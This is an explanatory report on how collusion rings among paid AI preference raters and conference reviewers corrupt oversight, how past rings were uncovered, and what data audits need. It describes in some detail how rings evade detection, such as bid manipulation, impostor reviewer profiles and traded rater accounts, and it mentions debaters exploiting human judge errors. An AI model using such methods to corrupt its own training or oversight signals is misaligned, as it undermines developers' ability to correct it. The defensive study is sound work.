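# Detecting collusion among human raters and reviewers in large pools

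## Why oversight relies on independent raters, and what counts as collusion

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots pay large pools of people, called raters, to judge the systems' outputs. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same question, or decide whether an answer is safe, and the companies turn these judgments into training data and test scores. The usual ways of combining the judgments assume that raters reach them separately. Collusion, a hidden agreement between raters to give judgments other than those each would give alone, breaks that assumption. A group of raters bound by such an agreement is a ring. Computer science conferences have had rings among reviewers of submitted papers, and competition authorities search public tenders for firms that rig their bids. Rater pools for AI are newer, and outsiders see far less of what happens inside them.

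### From a comparison to a trained model

The raw material is a preference dataset, a collection of human choices between two or more AI responses to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction). In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, one worker says the job is to "analyze, validate, and compare two answers" from two AI models.

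*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how developers use such choices to train a language model. Developers first train the model on curated examples of prompts and good responses. Raters then compare pairs of responses, and the developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which response people would choose and gives each response a score. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference pairs (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025).

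Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which calculates the chance that people prefer response A to response B from the difference between their scores: e^(A's score) / (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. Small shifts in the labels can have a large effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving the preference for one response from 50% to 53% moves the fitted score difference by about 0.12. The last training stage then multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At an illustrative λ of 0.1, even odds become 3.3 to 1. A ring could produce this shift by supplying 6% of the labels on an evenly matched pair and always voting the same way. This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the pair exactly. In practice, a ring would have to push the same kind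 of response across many prompts before a reward model learned the pattern.

AI judges now supply many of the comparisons. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes pipelines in which language models pick the preferred response and developers keep only the examples on which enough of these judges agree. Developers still use human raters too. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Much of this work goes through contractors. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, linked Amazon to 18 outside data firms, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each.

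People also provide the answers that developers use to check their AI judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. In one of their tests, the set held 100 human-labelled examples per task. When a few human labels influence many automatic ones, a colluding ring has fewer labels to corrupt.

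### Where oversight methods assume separate judges

Human judgment matters even more in scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Other methods split a hard question into easier ones for people to answer.

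These designs usually assume that a single human can give a clear and correct judgment on each piece of the question, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper disputes this assumption, arguing that experts will disagree about some of the pieces and that human reviewers share systematic biases.

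*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the same institute, treats the human judge as a source of partly random answers. A method can overcome random error by asking enough questions, but systematic error is harder because asking again brings back the same wrong answer. The post therefore proposes a weaker assumption, that humans are wrong on at most a small share of questions, and which ones is unknown. It lets the debater attacking a claim overrule human answers up to that share. The post acknowledges that debaters might steer towards unusual questions that humans mostly get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee a low one in the debate. A ring creates a similar difficulty because its members can answer honestly nearly everywhere and save their false judgments for the few questions they care about.

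Putting several judges on each question seems like the natural remedy, and the limited evidence on human judges is encouraging. Earlier debate experiments used one judge per case. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people under several arrangements and also combined individual answers into group votes. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The voting and discussion figures are not directly comparable, because the first count group decisions and the second count individuals. Still, the gain came from the debate and from combining separate answers, and raters in a ring no longer answer separately.

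### What independence is worth

Independent raters can agree often, since careful people will choose the same response without any contact when it is plainly better. The raters need only be conditionally independent, which means that, given the item and the raters' known traits, knowing one rater's judgment doesn't help predict another's.

The cost of losing it has a simple formula. If n raters err independently, the variance of their average error (a measure of how far it scatters) is 1/n of the variance for a single rater. If every pair of raters has errors that correlate at r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n - 1)r. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, uses the same relation. The effective number of raters, meaning the number of independent raters whose average would scatter equally, is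 therefore

n / (1 + (n - 1)r).

Five raters whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent raters (5/3). Hiring more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten panels of three AI judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

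Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that nobody has directly measured the correlation r for human preference raters. In their illustration, 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200, each group shares a contractor and working conditions, and r is 0.1 within a group. The 1,000 raters then count as about 48 independent raters. This correlation comes from shared circumstances and involves no misconduct.

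The effective number measures how precise an average is, but it is a poor way to detect a ring. Suppose five raters in a pool of 100 always vote together and the other 95 are independent. The formula gives an effective number of 83, which would not raise concern, yet the ring alone decides any item that goes to three of its members. Hossain and colleagues caution that their effective number of 3.5 does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They also found that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

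A more direct measure of a ring's power is the share of items on which it outvotes the other raters. Suppose the ring supplies a share f of all judgments, the platform assigns raters at random from a large pool, and ring members always vote together. With three raters per item, the ring has a majority on a share 3f²(1 - f) + f³ of items. The first term covers items with two ring members and one honest rater, and the second covers items with three ring members. With one rater per item, the ring decides a share f of items.

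| Ring's share of judgments | Items decided, one rater each | Ring majority, three raters each | Ring majority, five raters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

The protection shown in the table depends on honest raters agreeing with one another. When they split, a single ring member breaks the tie. Suppose 30% of honest raters would pick the response that the ring wants on an item, and the ring makes 10% of the judgments. With one rater per item, the ring raises the chance that its response wins from 30% to 37%, a gain of 7 points. With a majority vote of three raters, it raises that chance from 21.6% to 30.9%, a gain of more than 9 points. Extra votes therefore protect clear cases well but contested ones hardly at all, and a ring with an agenda would probably care most about contested ones.

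Many preference datasets lack even this protection. In the standard model that Liu and colleagues describe, each pair of responses has one label, which is treated as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. If a member of a collusion ring supplied that label, there is no second vote on the same pair to contradict it.

### Collusion and its look-alikes

Several other things make raters agree more than they should, and they call for different responses.

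A rater can find and submit a colleague's answers without the colleague's agreement or even knowledge, which is cheating but not collusion. If the colleague shares the answers willingly, the two are colluding. The labels would look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires evidence that the raters were in contact.

One person who runs several accounts is not, strictly speaking, colluding, but a person who controls 10% of the judgments has the same power in a majority vote as a ring that controls 10%. The useful evidence in this case concerns identity: who owns each account, who receives the pay and which device is used.

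Honest shared error is the hardest to separate from collusion, because well-meaning people can make the same mistake for the same reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that inconsistency in preference data runs in particular directions, so it does not simply cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Employers also produce agreement on purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI, in an early RLHF project, tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, then answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This open process would have made those raters agree with one another unusually often.

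Sometimes raters all disagree with a reference label because the label is wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three low-cost AI judges with human votes on 2,351 pairs of responses. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. But each pair had only one user's vote. If that user picked the response most readers would think worse, every competent judge would disagree with the vote. The study therefore does not call the pattern a shared error, and the same caution applies when checking human raters against a single reference label.

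### Why paid raters might coordinate

The most ordinary motive for collusion is a bonus for agreement. Preference questions usually have no correct answer on file, so some payment schemes compare raters with one another, and Liu and colleagues cite research on such contracts. A simple version pays two raters whenever their answers match. On an item where 70% of people prefer the first response, two careful raters match 58% of the time. Two raters who agree beforehand to always choose the first response match every time without reading anything. Screening raters by agreement creates a similar incentive, because a rater who fears losing the job has reason to find out what the others are answering.

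Raters can collude simply to save effort. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin on some items. When raters do this separately, their errors average out. When they save effort by sharing one set of answers, they make the same mistakes, and averaging no longer removes them. Raters who have no contact can also take the same shortcut, such as always picking the longer response, and be mistaken for a colluding group.

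An outsider might also pay raters to favour a product, a political position or a particular company's model, and some raters might push their own views unpaid. Liu and colleagues mention theoretical work on raters who misreport their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own interests. That work models what such raters could do and does not show that anyone has done it. Motive matters for detection because raters seeking a bonus gain from agreeing on every item, while raters with an agenda need to agree only on the items that serve it.

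### What is on record, and who gains

The published cases closest to a label ring involve fraud for pay. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a project that the data company Scale AI ran to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with gibberish, wrong information and AI-generated text, and many of them still got paid. Contributors can save effort on this scale without coordinating.

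AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade rater accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and on similar services. Buyers in low-wage countries use the accounts to earn European or American rates, and hide their location by routing their traffic through home internet connections elsewhere. One man in Kenya claimed to lead a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. These claims come from sellers in a market full of scams. The reporters paid another seller 100 dollars for an account and never received it. Outlier told them that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts when necessary.

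The team's leader described its business as earning wages. The reporting does show how someone could acquire the accounts needed to coordinate labels. In a project with 400 equally active accounts, a manager who controlled 40 would supply 10% of the judgments. But the reporting does not show raters agreeing on which response should win, or an outsider paying for a particular label, and it leaves open whether either has happened in a developer's preference data.

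Finding such a person would be harder than finding a reviewer ring or a cartel, because preference datasets seldom show who benefits. When reviewers collude, the papers that benefit have named authors, and when firms rig a tender, one of them wins the contract, so an investigator can start with whoever gained and work back to the people who helped. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets open to analysis typically hold the prompt, the responses and the choice, often with a timestamp, and only sometimes an identifier for the rater. An investigator can't tell from such a record who would profit if the first response won. Comparisons between rival companies' models are a partial exception, provided that the dataset keeps the models' names. In other cases, the benefit may lie in a habit that the trained model learns from thousands of labels, such as praising one brand,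 and no single label would reveal it. Investigators therefore usually have to start with the raters and how they agree.

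## How reviewer collusion rings worked and how they were found

Several computer science conferences have investigated reviewers who colluded, and some have published their findings. Most of the known cases were found through tips, leaks and long manual work, even though investigators could start from the authors who stood to gain.

### How a paper gets its reviewers

Computer scientists present much of their most important work at conferences, and hiring and promotion can depend on getting into a few of them. Michael Littman, a Brown University professor who has helped to organise several large conferences, described the selection process in a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM. One or two program chairs run the process, with several hundred area chairs and about 5,000 reviewers under them. Authors submit papers without their names. Reviewers look at the titles and abstracts and bid,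 which means marking the papers they feel qualified to review. The program chairs then assign the papers, following the bids where they can and keeping reviewers away from papers on which they have declared a conflict of interest, such as a close working relationship with an author. The reviewers write their reviews, read one another's and try to agree on whether to recommend accepting or rejecting each paper.

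Conferences accept only 15% to 25% of submissions, and luck plays a large part in which ones. Littman cites a 2014 experiment in which the organisers of a leading machine learning conference had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. When honest reviewers disagree this much, one or two friendly votes can decide whether a paper is accepted. Many reviewers also have their own papers at the same conference, so they can trade favourable reviews.

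Large conferences assign papers to reviewers mostly by software. In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) explain how they did this for AAAI 2021, an AI conference with over 9,000 submissions and nearly 10,000 reviewers. The software first gave each possible pair of reviewer and paper a suitability score between 0 and 1, based on subject keywords and on how closely the paper resembled the reviewer's earlier publications. It then raised that score to a power set by the reviewer's bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". Because the scores lie below 1, a smaller power gives a higher result. A reviewer with a suitability of 0.3 who bid "eager" would score 0.74 (0.3^0.25), ahead of a much better qualified reviewer who scored 0.7 and did not bid. Finally, the software looked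 for the assignments with the highest total score, subject to limits on each reviewer's workload, a ban on conflicts of interest and penalties for undesirable combinations.

Reviewers can hide a conflict of interest to review a friend's paper, and authors can invent conflicts to keep critical experts from reviewing theirs. At AAAI 2021, one user listed 35 email domains as affiliations, and another declared conflicts with 57 people who had not declared one in return. The chairs inspected such cases by hand and removed the conflicts that looked unjustified. To find hidden conflicts, they searched a public database of computer science publications. They barred reviewers from papers by anyone they had published with in the previous five years, or had ever published more than six papers with. They also used publication histories to guess who had supervised whom. Publication records don't show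 private agreements between researchers who have never published together.

### The ring Littman described

Littman's article describes a collusion ring at an unnamed AI conference. Members wrote and submitted papers, then told one another the titles so they could recognize each other's work despite blind review. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid on one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Members who were assigned these papers wrote very positive reviews, and may also have lobbied area chairs in private.

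Ring members also occasionally sent threatening emails to other reviewers when they found out who those reviewers were and thought they could sway them. Some members temporarily changed their names in the conference software during the discussion. Littman guesses that they did this to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

Bidding makes a small ring effective. Suppose each paper has three reviewers and an author has ten accomplices among 5,000 reviewers. If the chairs assigned reviewers at random, the chance that two or more accomplices would review the paper would be about 1 in 93,000. With bidding, the accomplices only have to outscore the honest reviewers, many of whom will not have bid on that paper. Calculations based on random assignment therefore greatly understate the danger of a small ring in a pool where raters can choose their items.

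The conference's program chairs discovered the ring and, according to Littman, spent "countless hours" on their analysis. Littman does not say what first made them look. His account is second-hand, and although he had "no reason to doubt their conclusions", he published no evidence that outsiders could check. Some of the ring's activity, including the bids, duplicate accounts and name changes, would have left traces in the conference's own records. The exchange of titles and the threats took place elsewhere, so the chairs could see them only if a participant or a target handed over the messages.

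Littman hoped publicity would encourage people to leave rings that senior colleagues had drawn them into. In Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* (2021), Littman said many scholars had been in touch since the article to explain "what was happening behind the scenes". The piece also mentions three 2019 conferences that had found evidence of such practices.

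### Two inquiries into one paper

The best-documented case involves a paper at the 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA). Its author Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide shortly before the conference. According to Retraction Watch's *After grad student suicide, misconduct findings, university suspends professor* (2021), the death led to allegations that someone had compromised the paper's review and that Chen's supervisor, Tao Li, had coerced Chen into publishing faulty results. Anonymous emails circulated among computer architects, and in June 2019 members of the field asked ACM and IEEE, the two societies behind the conference, to investigate.

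The first inquiry relied on interviews. Falsafi and Torrellas, who chaired the societies' computer architecture groups, describe it in *Information about the ISCA'19 investigation*. Two leading members of the program committee and two senior researchers from outside it questioned committee members, with representatives of both societies taking part. No interviewee reported improper behaviour. In *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*, Falsafi and Torrellas announced that there was "no evidence of misconduct" in the review.

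That conclusion came into doubt in January 2020, when an anonymous blogger posted confidential material from the conference, including reviewers' comments, submission details and authors' names. This was the first verifiable evidence that someone had broken the secrecy of the review, according to ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021). ACM also learned of a witness whom the first inquiry had not interviewed. It set up a new committee with IEEE and hired a law firm and forensic investigators. Over more than 800 hours of work, they contacted about 75 members of the program committee, interviewed roughly 20 people, went through hundreds of messages and social media posts, and examined several devices.

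This time, ACM's publications board found "clear and convincing evidence" that several people had repeatedly passed on the names and scores of reviewers. They had also colluded to support a submission by getting others to draft messages for the conference's review system. The board found equally strong evidence that an author had coerced a co-author to go ahead with a paper despite the co-author's repeated doubts about its results. The investigators also found breaches of reviewer confidentiality at two other computer architecture conferences, HPCA 2019 and ASPLOS 2017. Penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban.

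ACM at first withheld the names of those it had punished. Its ethics committee later identified Li in *Upholding ACM's Principles* (Communications of the ACM), which describes dozens of messages. Li had told Chen who the reviewers were and how they had scored the paper, then asked Chen to draft supportive messages and passed them to reviewers. Reviewers twice posted what Chen had written. In the ASPLOS 2017 case, Li shared a reviewer's login with students so they could download confidential drafts. ACM revoked Li's membership in June 2021.

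A statistical test would have had very little data from which to detect the collusion at ISCA, because it centred on a single paper. To anyone reading the review system, the ghost-written messages would have looked like ordinary support from a colleague. Investigators proved the collusion with private messages, which they obtained only after someone had leaked part of the story.

The investigators saw signs of further wrongdoing but could not tie it to particular people with enough certainty. ACM published no finding about what led to Chen's death, and its director of publications would not tell Retraction Watch whether the outcome was connected to the death. ACM SIGARCH, the society's computer architecture group, also reported allegations that people at other conferences had asked for support for papers under review. ACM was still investigating those claims.

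ASPLOS 2021 is another case of an allegation without a finding. In November 2020, during reviewing, the researcher T. N. Vijaykumar published a blog post titled "Potential Organized Fraud in On-Going ASPLOS Reviews". Christos Kozyrakis, co-chair of the program committee, told Retraction Watch that the committee had neither the means nor the authority to find out whether the fraud existed. ACM's published findings cover ASPLOS 2017 but not the 2021 conference, so they neither support nor refute the claim.

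The chairs could limit the damage a ring might cause. In a statement on the ASPLOS website, they explained that reviewers could not bid that year, every paper had at least five reviewers, and reviewers did not know one another's identities during the discussion. The chairs had asked committee members to report unreasonable praise or criticism, and they watched for reviews that abruptly changed in score or tone. The conference software logged every access and edit. Berger and Kozyrakis, who signed the statement, admitted that one friendly reviewer could still push a marginal paper over the line. They thought it would be much harder for two or three to rescue a weak paper without anyone noticing.

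### Fake reviewers with real university addresses

Some researchers needed no accomplices because they reviewed their own papers. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at OpenReview, a non-profit platform that handles submissions and reviews for most of the top AI conferences, found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. An impostor signed up as another researcher, giving that researcher's affiliation and publications but an email address that the impostor controlled. Once accepted as a reviewer, the impostor tried to get assigned to papers submitted under their own real name, then praised them. To get the assignment, impostors bid on the papers, or adjusted the fake profile or the wording of the paper until the matching software paired the two. Some ran several fake profiles to improve their chances, while others traded favourable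 reviews with another dishonest researcher.

These profiles passed the usual checks. Program chairs saw a qualified reviewer's publication record, but it belonged to the real scholar whose name the impostor had taken. OpenReview sent a verification link to each of the 94 email addresses, and someone clicked every one. Of these addresses, 92 belonged to reputable universities and two used the domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, which are extra addresses that deliver to the same mailbox. An impostor with access to a university account could therefore create an address that resembled a real scholar's name and matched the claimed employer, or ask an accomplice elsewhere to do so. Many conferences also import their reviewer lists from previous years, so an impostor who got in once might receive invitations for years.

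The verification message showed that someone controlled the mailbox, but not who that person was. Shah told Retraction Watch (*University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review*, 2025) that a speaker at a peer review congress that same month had urged greater reliance on institutional addresses. Shah advised combining several kinds of identity check. The trade in rater accounts creates a similar problem for annotation platforms.

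OpenReview's staff uncovered the profiles in lengthy investigations for several conferences, between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. Shah and colleagues do not say what first raised suspicion, but they suggest looking closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline and checking whether a reviewer's earlier papers came from the same account or email address. They also mention internet addresses and browser fingerprints, which are combinations of settings that can help to recognise a device. An investigator could collect all of this account evidence before the suspect had submitted any reviews.

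We cannot tell from the figure of 94 how common such fraud is, because Shah and colleagues do not report how many profiles the staff examined or how many impostors they might have missed.

### The ICLR 2026 leak and the rollback

The organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) faced a different problem in November 2025, when reviewers' identities leaked halfway through the review process. According to ICLR's timeline, the organisers learned on the morning of 27 November that a flaw in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of over ten thousand papers, or 45% of the conference, and the data were circulating online. By the next morning, a commenter had identified reviewers in public comments on 600 papers.

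People soon tried to exploit the leak. The organisers heard of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and their investigation found outsiders who were harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. They also received reports that some people might have known about the flaw since 11 November. Any score changed between that date and the flaw's discovery was therefore open to suspicion.

In this case, a security report and people coming forward first raised suspicion, and the organisers had to act before they could establish who had done what. On the afternoon of 27 November, they stopped all editing of reviews. The next day they restored the text and score of every review to what they had been when the discussion period began, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. They had considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided it would be too much extra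 work.

The rollback was possible because OpenReview had kept earlier, dated versions of the reviews. If a reviewer had raised a paper's score from 4 to 8 on 20 November, for example, the chairs could restore the 4 without deciding whether a good reply from the authors or a bribe had caused the change. The chairs also needed to know how far back to go. ICLR explained in a later retrospective that the flaw had entered the software at the beginning of the discussion period, three weeks before someone copied the data. Scores from before the discussion period could not have been influenced by names obtained through the flaw.

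A company that discovered secret contact between its raters could restore the labels from before the contact began, if it had kept every version and knew roughly when that was. If its software overwrote old answers, the company would have to either use suspect labels or throw them away.

Rolling back the scores erased legitimate changes along with any corrupt ones, since reviewers often change their scores for good reasons after reading the authors' replies. The new area chairs had to read the discussions and work out what would probably have happened. A rollback also doesn't undo earlier collusion, so a ring that had traded bids and inflated its first reviews would have kept those scores.

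The organisers later reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance looked similar to previous years, and took this as a sign that their approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole but is weak evidence about individual papers, because a few dozen corrupt outcomes among the 13,763 papers that received a decision would hardly show in the overall trend. The organisers also investigated the reported cases of collusion, threats and harassment, banned the offenders who belonged to the ICLR community and rejected their submissions. ICML, another large machine learning conference, doubled its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for security audits.

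### How suspicion starts, and which rings escape it

None of these public accounts describes a statistical test that found a ring unaided. A statement by ICLR (2024) comes closest. The conference's organisers used automated scripts for much of an investigation that found evidence of collusion by groups of reviewers and authors. But they began it after several problems had come to their attention, and it also covered plagiarism and papers submitted to two conferences at once. The statement does not say what the scripts measured or how much human work was needed to confirm the collusion. In it, the organisers asked anyone with further evidence to come forward, anonymously if they wished.

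Leyton-Brown and colleagues write that most earlier conferences relied on area chairs, spot checks of discussions and whistle-blowers to find collusion, and that these methods are labour-intensive and scale poorly. Their system discarded bids that resembled a collusion ring's, without trying to prove that anyone had cheated.

An AI developer can expect less help of this kind. Reviewers read one another's reviews and can object when a weak paper gets lavish praise, whereas a rater who works alone comparing chatbot answers may never see anyone else's choices. A contract worker may also fear losing the job for reporting a colleague. An anonymous channel for tips, like the phone and email lines that ACM opened for its second inquiry, would cost little and could reveal private agreements that don't appear in any dataset. Developers would still have to rely more than conferences have on statistical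 screens for initial detection, and investigators would need account records and messages to follow up on the flagged cases.

The rings that have been caught may not be typical. Tips, for example, are more likely to expose rings with an unhappy member. In a hypothetical set of 100 rings, 20 include someone who joined under pressure. If half of those 20 are discovered but only 5% of the other 80 are, investigators will know of 14 rings, 10 of which involve pressure. They might conclude that most rings depend on coercion, when 80 of the 100 do not. Any detection method that finds some kinds of ring more easily than others will create a similar bias.

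For the same reason, we can't tell how many rings exist from the number of scandals. In 2023, a working group of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, heard evidence that abuse of peer review had increased significantly. Aiken and Amato, who led the group, called it the most immediate and serious threat to research integrity in their field in *New CRA Report Addresses Growing Integrity Concerns in Computing Research*, based on testimony from conference chairs, professional societies and others who deal with misconduct. ICLR's organisers reported finding a "handful of cases" among more than 7,000 submissions in 2024, but that count leaves out any rings that their scripts and informants missed.

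## What the data must contain before any test can work

To find raters who coordinate, an auditor has to know who judged each item, what each person answered and how the item reached them. Many preference datasets leave some of this out because a developer can train a reward model without it.

### The fields and their uses

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Stable rater identifier | Link one person's judgments across items and estimate that person's habits |
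| Item identifier | Find the items that two raters have both judged |
| Original label | See each answer before anyone merged or corrected it |
| Submission time and time spent | Find bursts of matching answers and see who answered first |
| Order of presentation | Separate real agreement from a habit of picking the first response |
| Assignment rule | Calculate how much overlap to expect by chance |
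| Vendor or team | Define groups to test and compare colleagues with outsiders |
| Account and payment links | Find one person behind several accounts |

Without a rater identifier, an auditor can't measure excess agreement, meaning agreement between raters beyond what the items and each rater's habits predict. One way to estimate those habits appears in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026). Each rater gets a table of nine probabilities, which give how often the rater answers A, B or "tie" when the true preference is A, B or a tie. An algorithm estimates the true preferences from everyone's answers, uses them to update the tables, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The calculation assumes that raters are conditionally independent. A high reliability score doesn't prove that a rater is honest, because a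 ring that outvoted honest raters on enough items would pull the estimated truth towards its own answers and score well.

An auditor needs each rater's original labels because a merged label depends partly on the merging rule. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each comparison. It found that the expert majority and the crowdworker majority chose opposite winners between 2.5% and 29.8% of the time, depending on the rule for breaking ties. Merging can also hide a collusion ring's votes. If a platform shows raters the majority answer and lets them revise their own, the revised labels will agree whether or not anyone colluded.

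Response times need careful handling. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response time to estimate how strongly a rater prefers one answer, compares each rater's times only with that rater's own times on texts of similar length, because people work at different speeds. In MultiPref, the recorded time also includes writing justifications. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recorded conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, the average conversation took about nine minutes, but the longest took almost five hours because some participants worked in several sessions. Submission times can show that two raters entered the same 30 answers a few minutes apart.

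Recording the order in which each rater saw the responses helps separate laziness from collusion. Two raters who always pick the response on the left will agree every time if the platform shows everyone the same order, and about half the time if it shuffles the order separately for each rater. An auditor who knows the order can spot the habit directly. It also helps to record what else was on the screen. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle personal information, each rater saw an AI-written analysis of the two responses. Such an analysis gives honest raters a common reason to agree.

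### Keeping the records without exposing the raters

Several of these fields describe the workers as well as the work. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that collecting individual identifiers may raise privacy concerns on sensitive tasks. Its method instead predicts ratings from demographics and survey answers, without linking responses to individuals. That method would not work for a collusion audit, because two people with the same profile would look alike even if only one belonged to a ring.

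*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) uses eight public datasets that show which annotator labelled each example but keep the annotators anonymous, and its method does not need demographics. A collusion audit can begin with the same information. Kirk and colleagues derived participants' pseudonyms from their worker IDs on Prolific, a recruitment platform. Anthropic's dataset for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) numbers the participants from 0 to 318 and shows which of two work platforms each one came from, so an auditor can compare people and groups without knowing anyone's name.

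Payment and device records are more intrusive. A platform can replace each bank account or device number with a code generated from a secret key, so an auditor can see that two raters share an account without seeing the account number. Separate staff can hold the key and the real names, and release them only for cases that a screen has flagged. Pseudonyms protect people less in a small team, where a colleague might recognise someone from their country and working hours. A company can therefore keep the vendor and exact times for internal audits and remove or blur them in a public release.

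### How little two raters share

Even with every field in place, there may be too few shared items to test. Suppose a platform has 1,000 raters and 100,000 comparisons, and assigns three random raters to each comparison. That makes 300,000 labels, or 300 per rater. On each item, a rater has two fellow raters out of a possible 999, so the expected overlap between any two people is

300 × 2 / 999 ≈ 0.6 items.

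About 55% of pairs of raters share no items, and about 2% share three or more. Testing individual pairs is nearly hopeless with so little data. If honest raters agree 65% of the time, about 2,700 of the roughly 9,900 pairs that share exactly three items would match on all three by chance.

Collusion is much easier to detect when the auditor already has a group in mind. A team of 20 contains 190 pairs, which together have about 114 shared judgments (one pair's answers to one item). Honest raters would match on about 74 of these, give or take 5. A ring that always voted together would match on all 114 and be obvious, but one that coordinated on only 5% of items would match on about 76, which is within ordinary variation. The number of shared judgments rises quickly with group size, from about 6 for a team of five to about 736 for a team of 50. These figures apply to groups chosen in advance.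 Searching for an unknown ring is much harder because there are more than 10^41 possible groups of 20.

Even when each item has many raters, two raters may have few items in common. *QuMATL* (2025) describes CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 people labelled about 200 images each from a set of 10,000, giving roughly 51 labels per image. If the organisers assigned images at random, an average pair of raters would share only about four images.

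Limiting each person's workload makes the problem worse. *PrivacyAlign* drew on 599 people and let each judge only six items. The limit brings in many people and keeps any one account from having much influence, but it leaves almost no record of anyone's habits. Twenty colluding accounts would supply just 120 labels, and no two of them could share more than six items.

### Giving everyone some of the same items

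A block of common items solves much of this problem. If all 1,000 raters judge the same 50 comparisons, every pair of raters shares at least 50 items. The block adds 50,000 labels, a sixth more than the original 300,000. If the total number of labels is fixed, each rater has 250 left for ordinary comparisons, and the platform can cover about 83,000 of these instead of 100,000. Reaching the same overlap by adding random raters would take 23 raters per comparison, or 2.3 million labels.

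Fifty shared items make it possible to test single pairs. If honest raters agree 65% of the time, independently on each item, the chance that even one honest pair in the whole pool matches on all 50 is about 1 in 4,500. Honest people must disagree on the items, because everyone would match on easy questions. The number of shared judgments can exaggerate the evidence. A team of 20 that labels the same 50 items would have 9,500 shared judgments, but these come from only 1,000 labels, so they are far from independent.

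Common items also make it easier to compare groups. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether AI labels can pass as human, used only datasets with at least 80 items on which each of two groups had at least two raters. No item in the 1,000-rater example has the four raters this requires. If all 1,000 raters labeled the same 80 items, the data would meet this standard for any two groups, but that would take 80,000 labels.

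The thousandth vote on a comparison adds very little to reward model training. A platform could instead split its pool at random into ten batches of 100 raters and give each batch its own block of 50 items. The same 50,000 labels would then cover 500 comparisons. But only about a tenth of all rater pairs would share a block, so the auditor could no longer compare the labels of most pairs within a ring.

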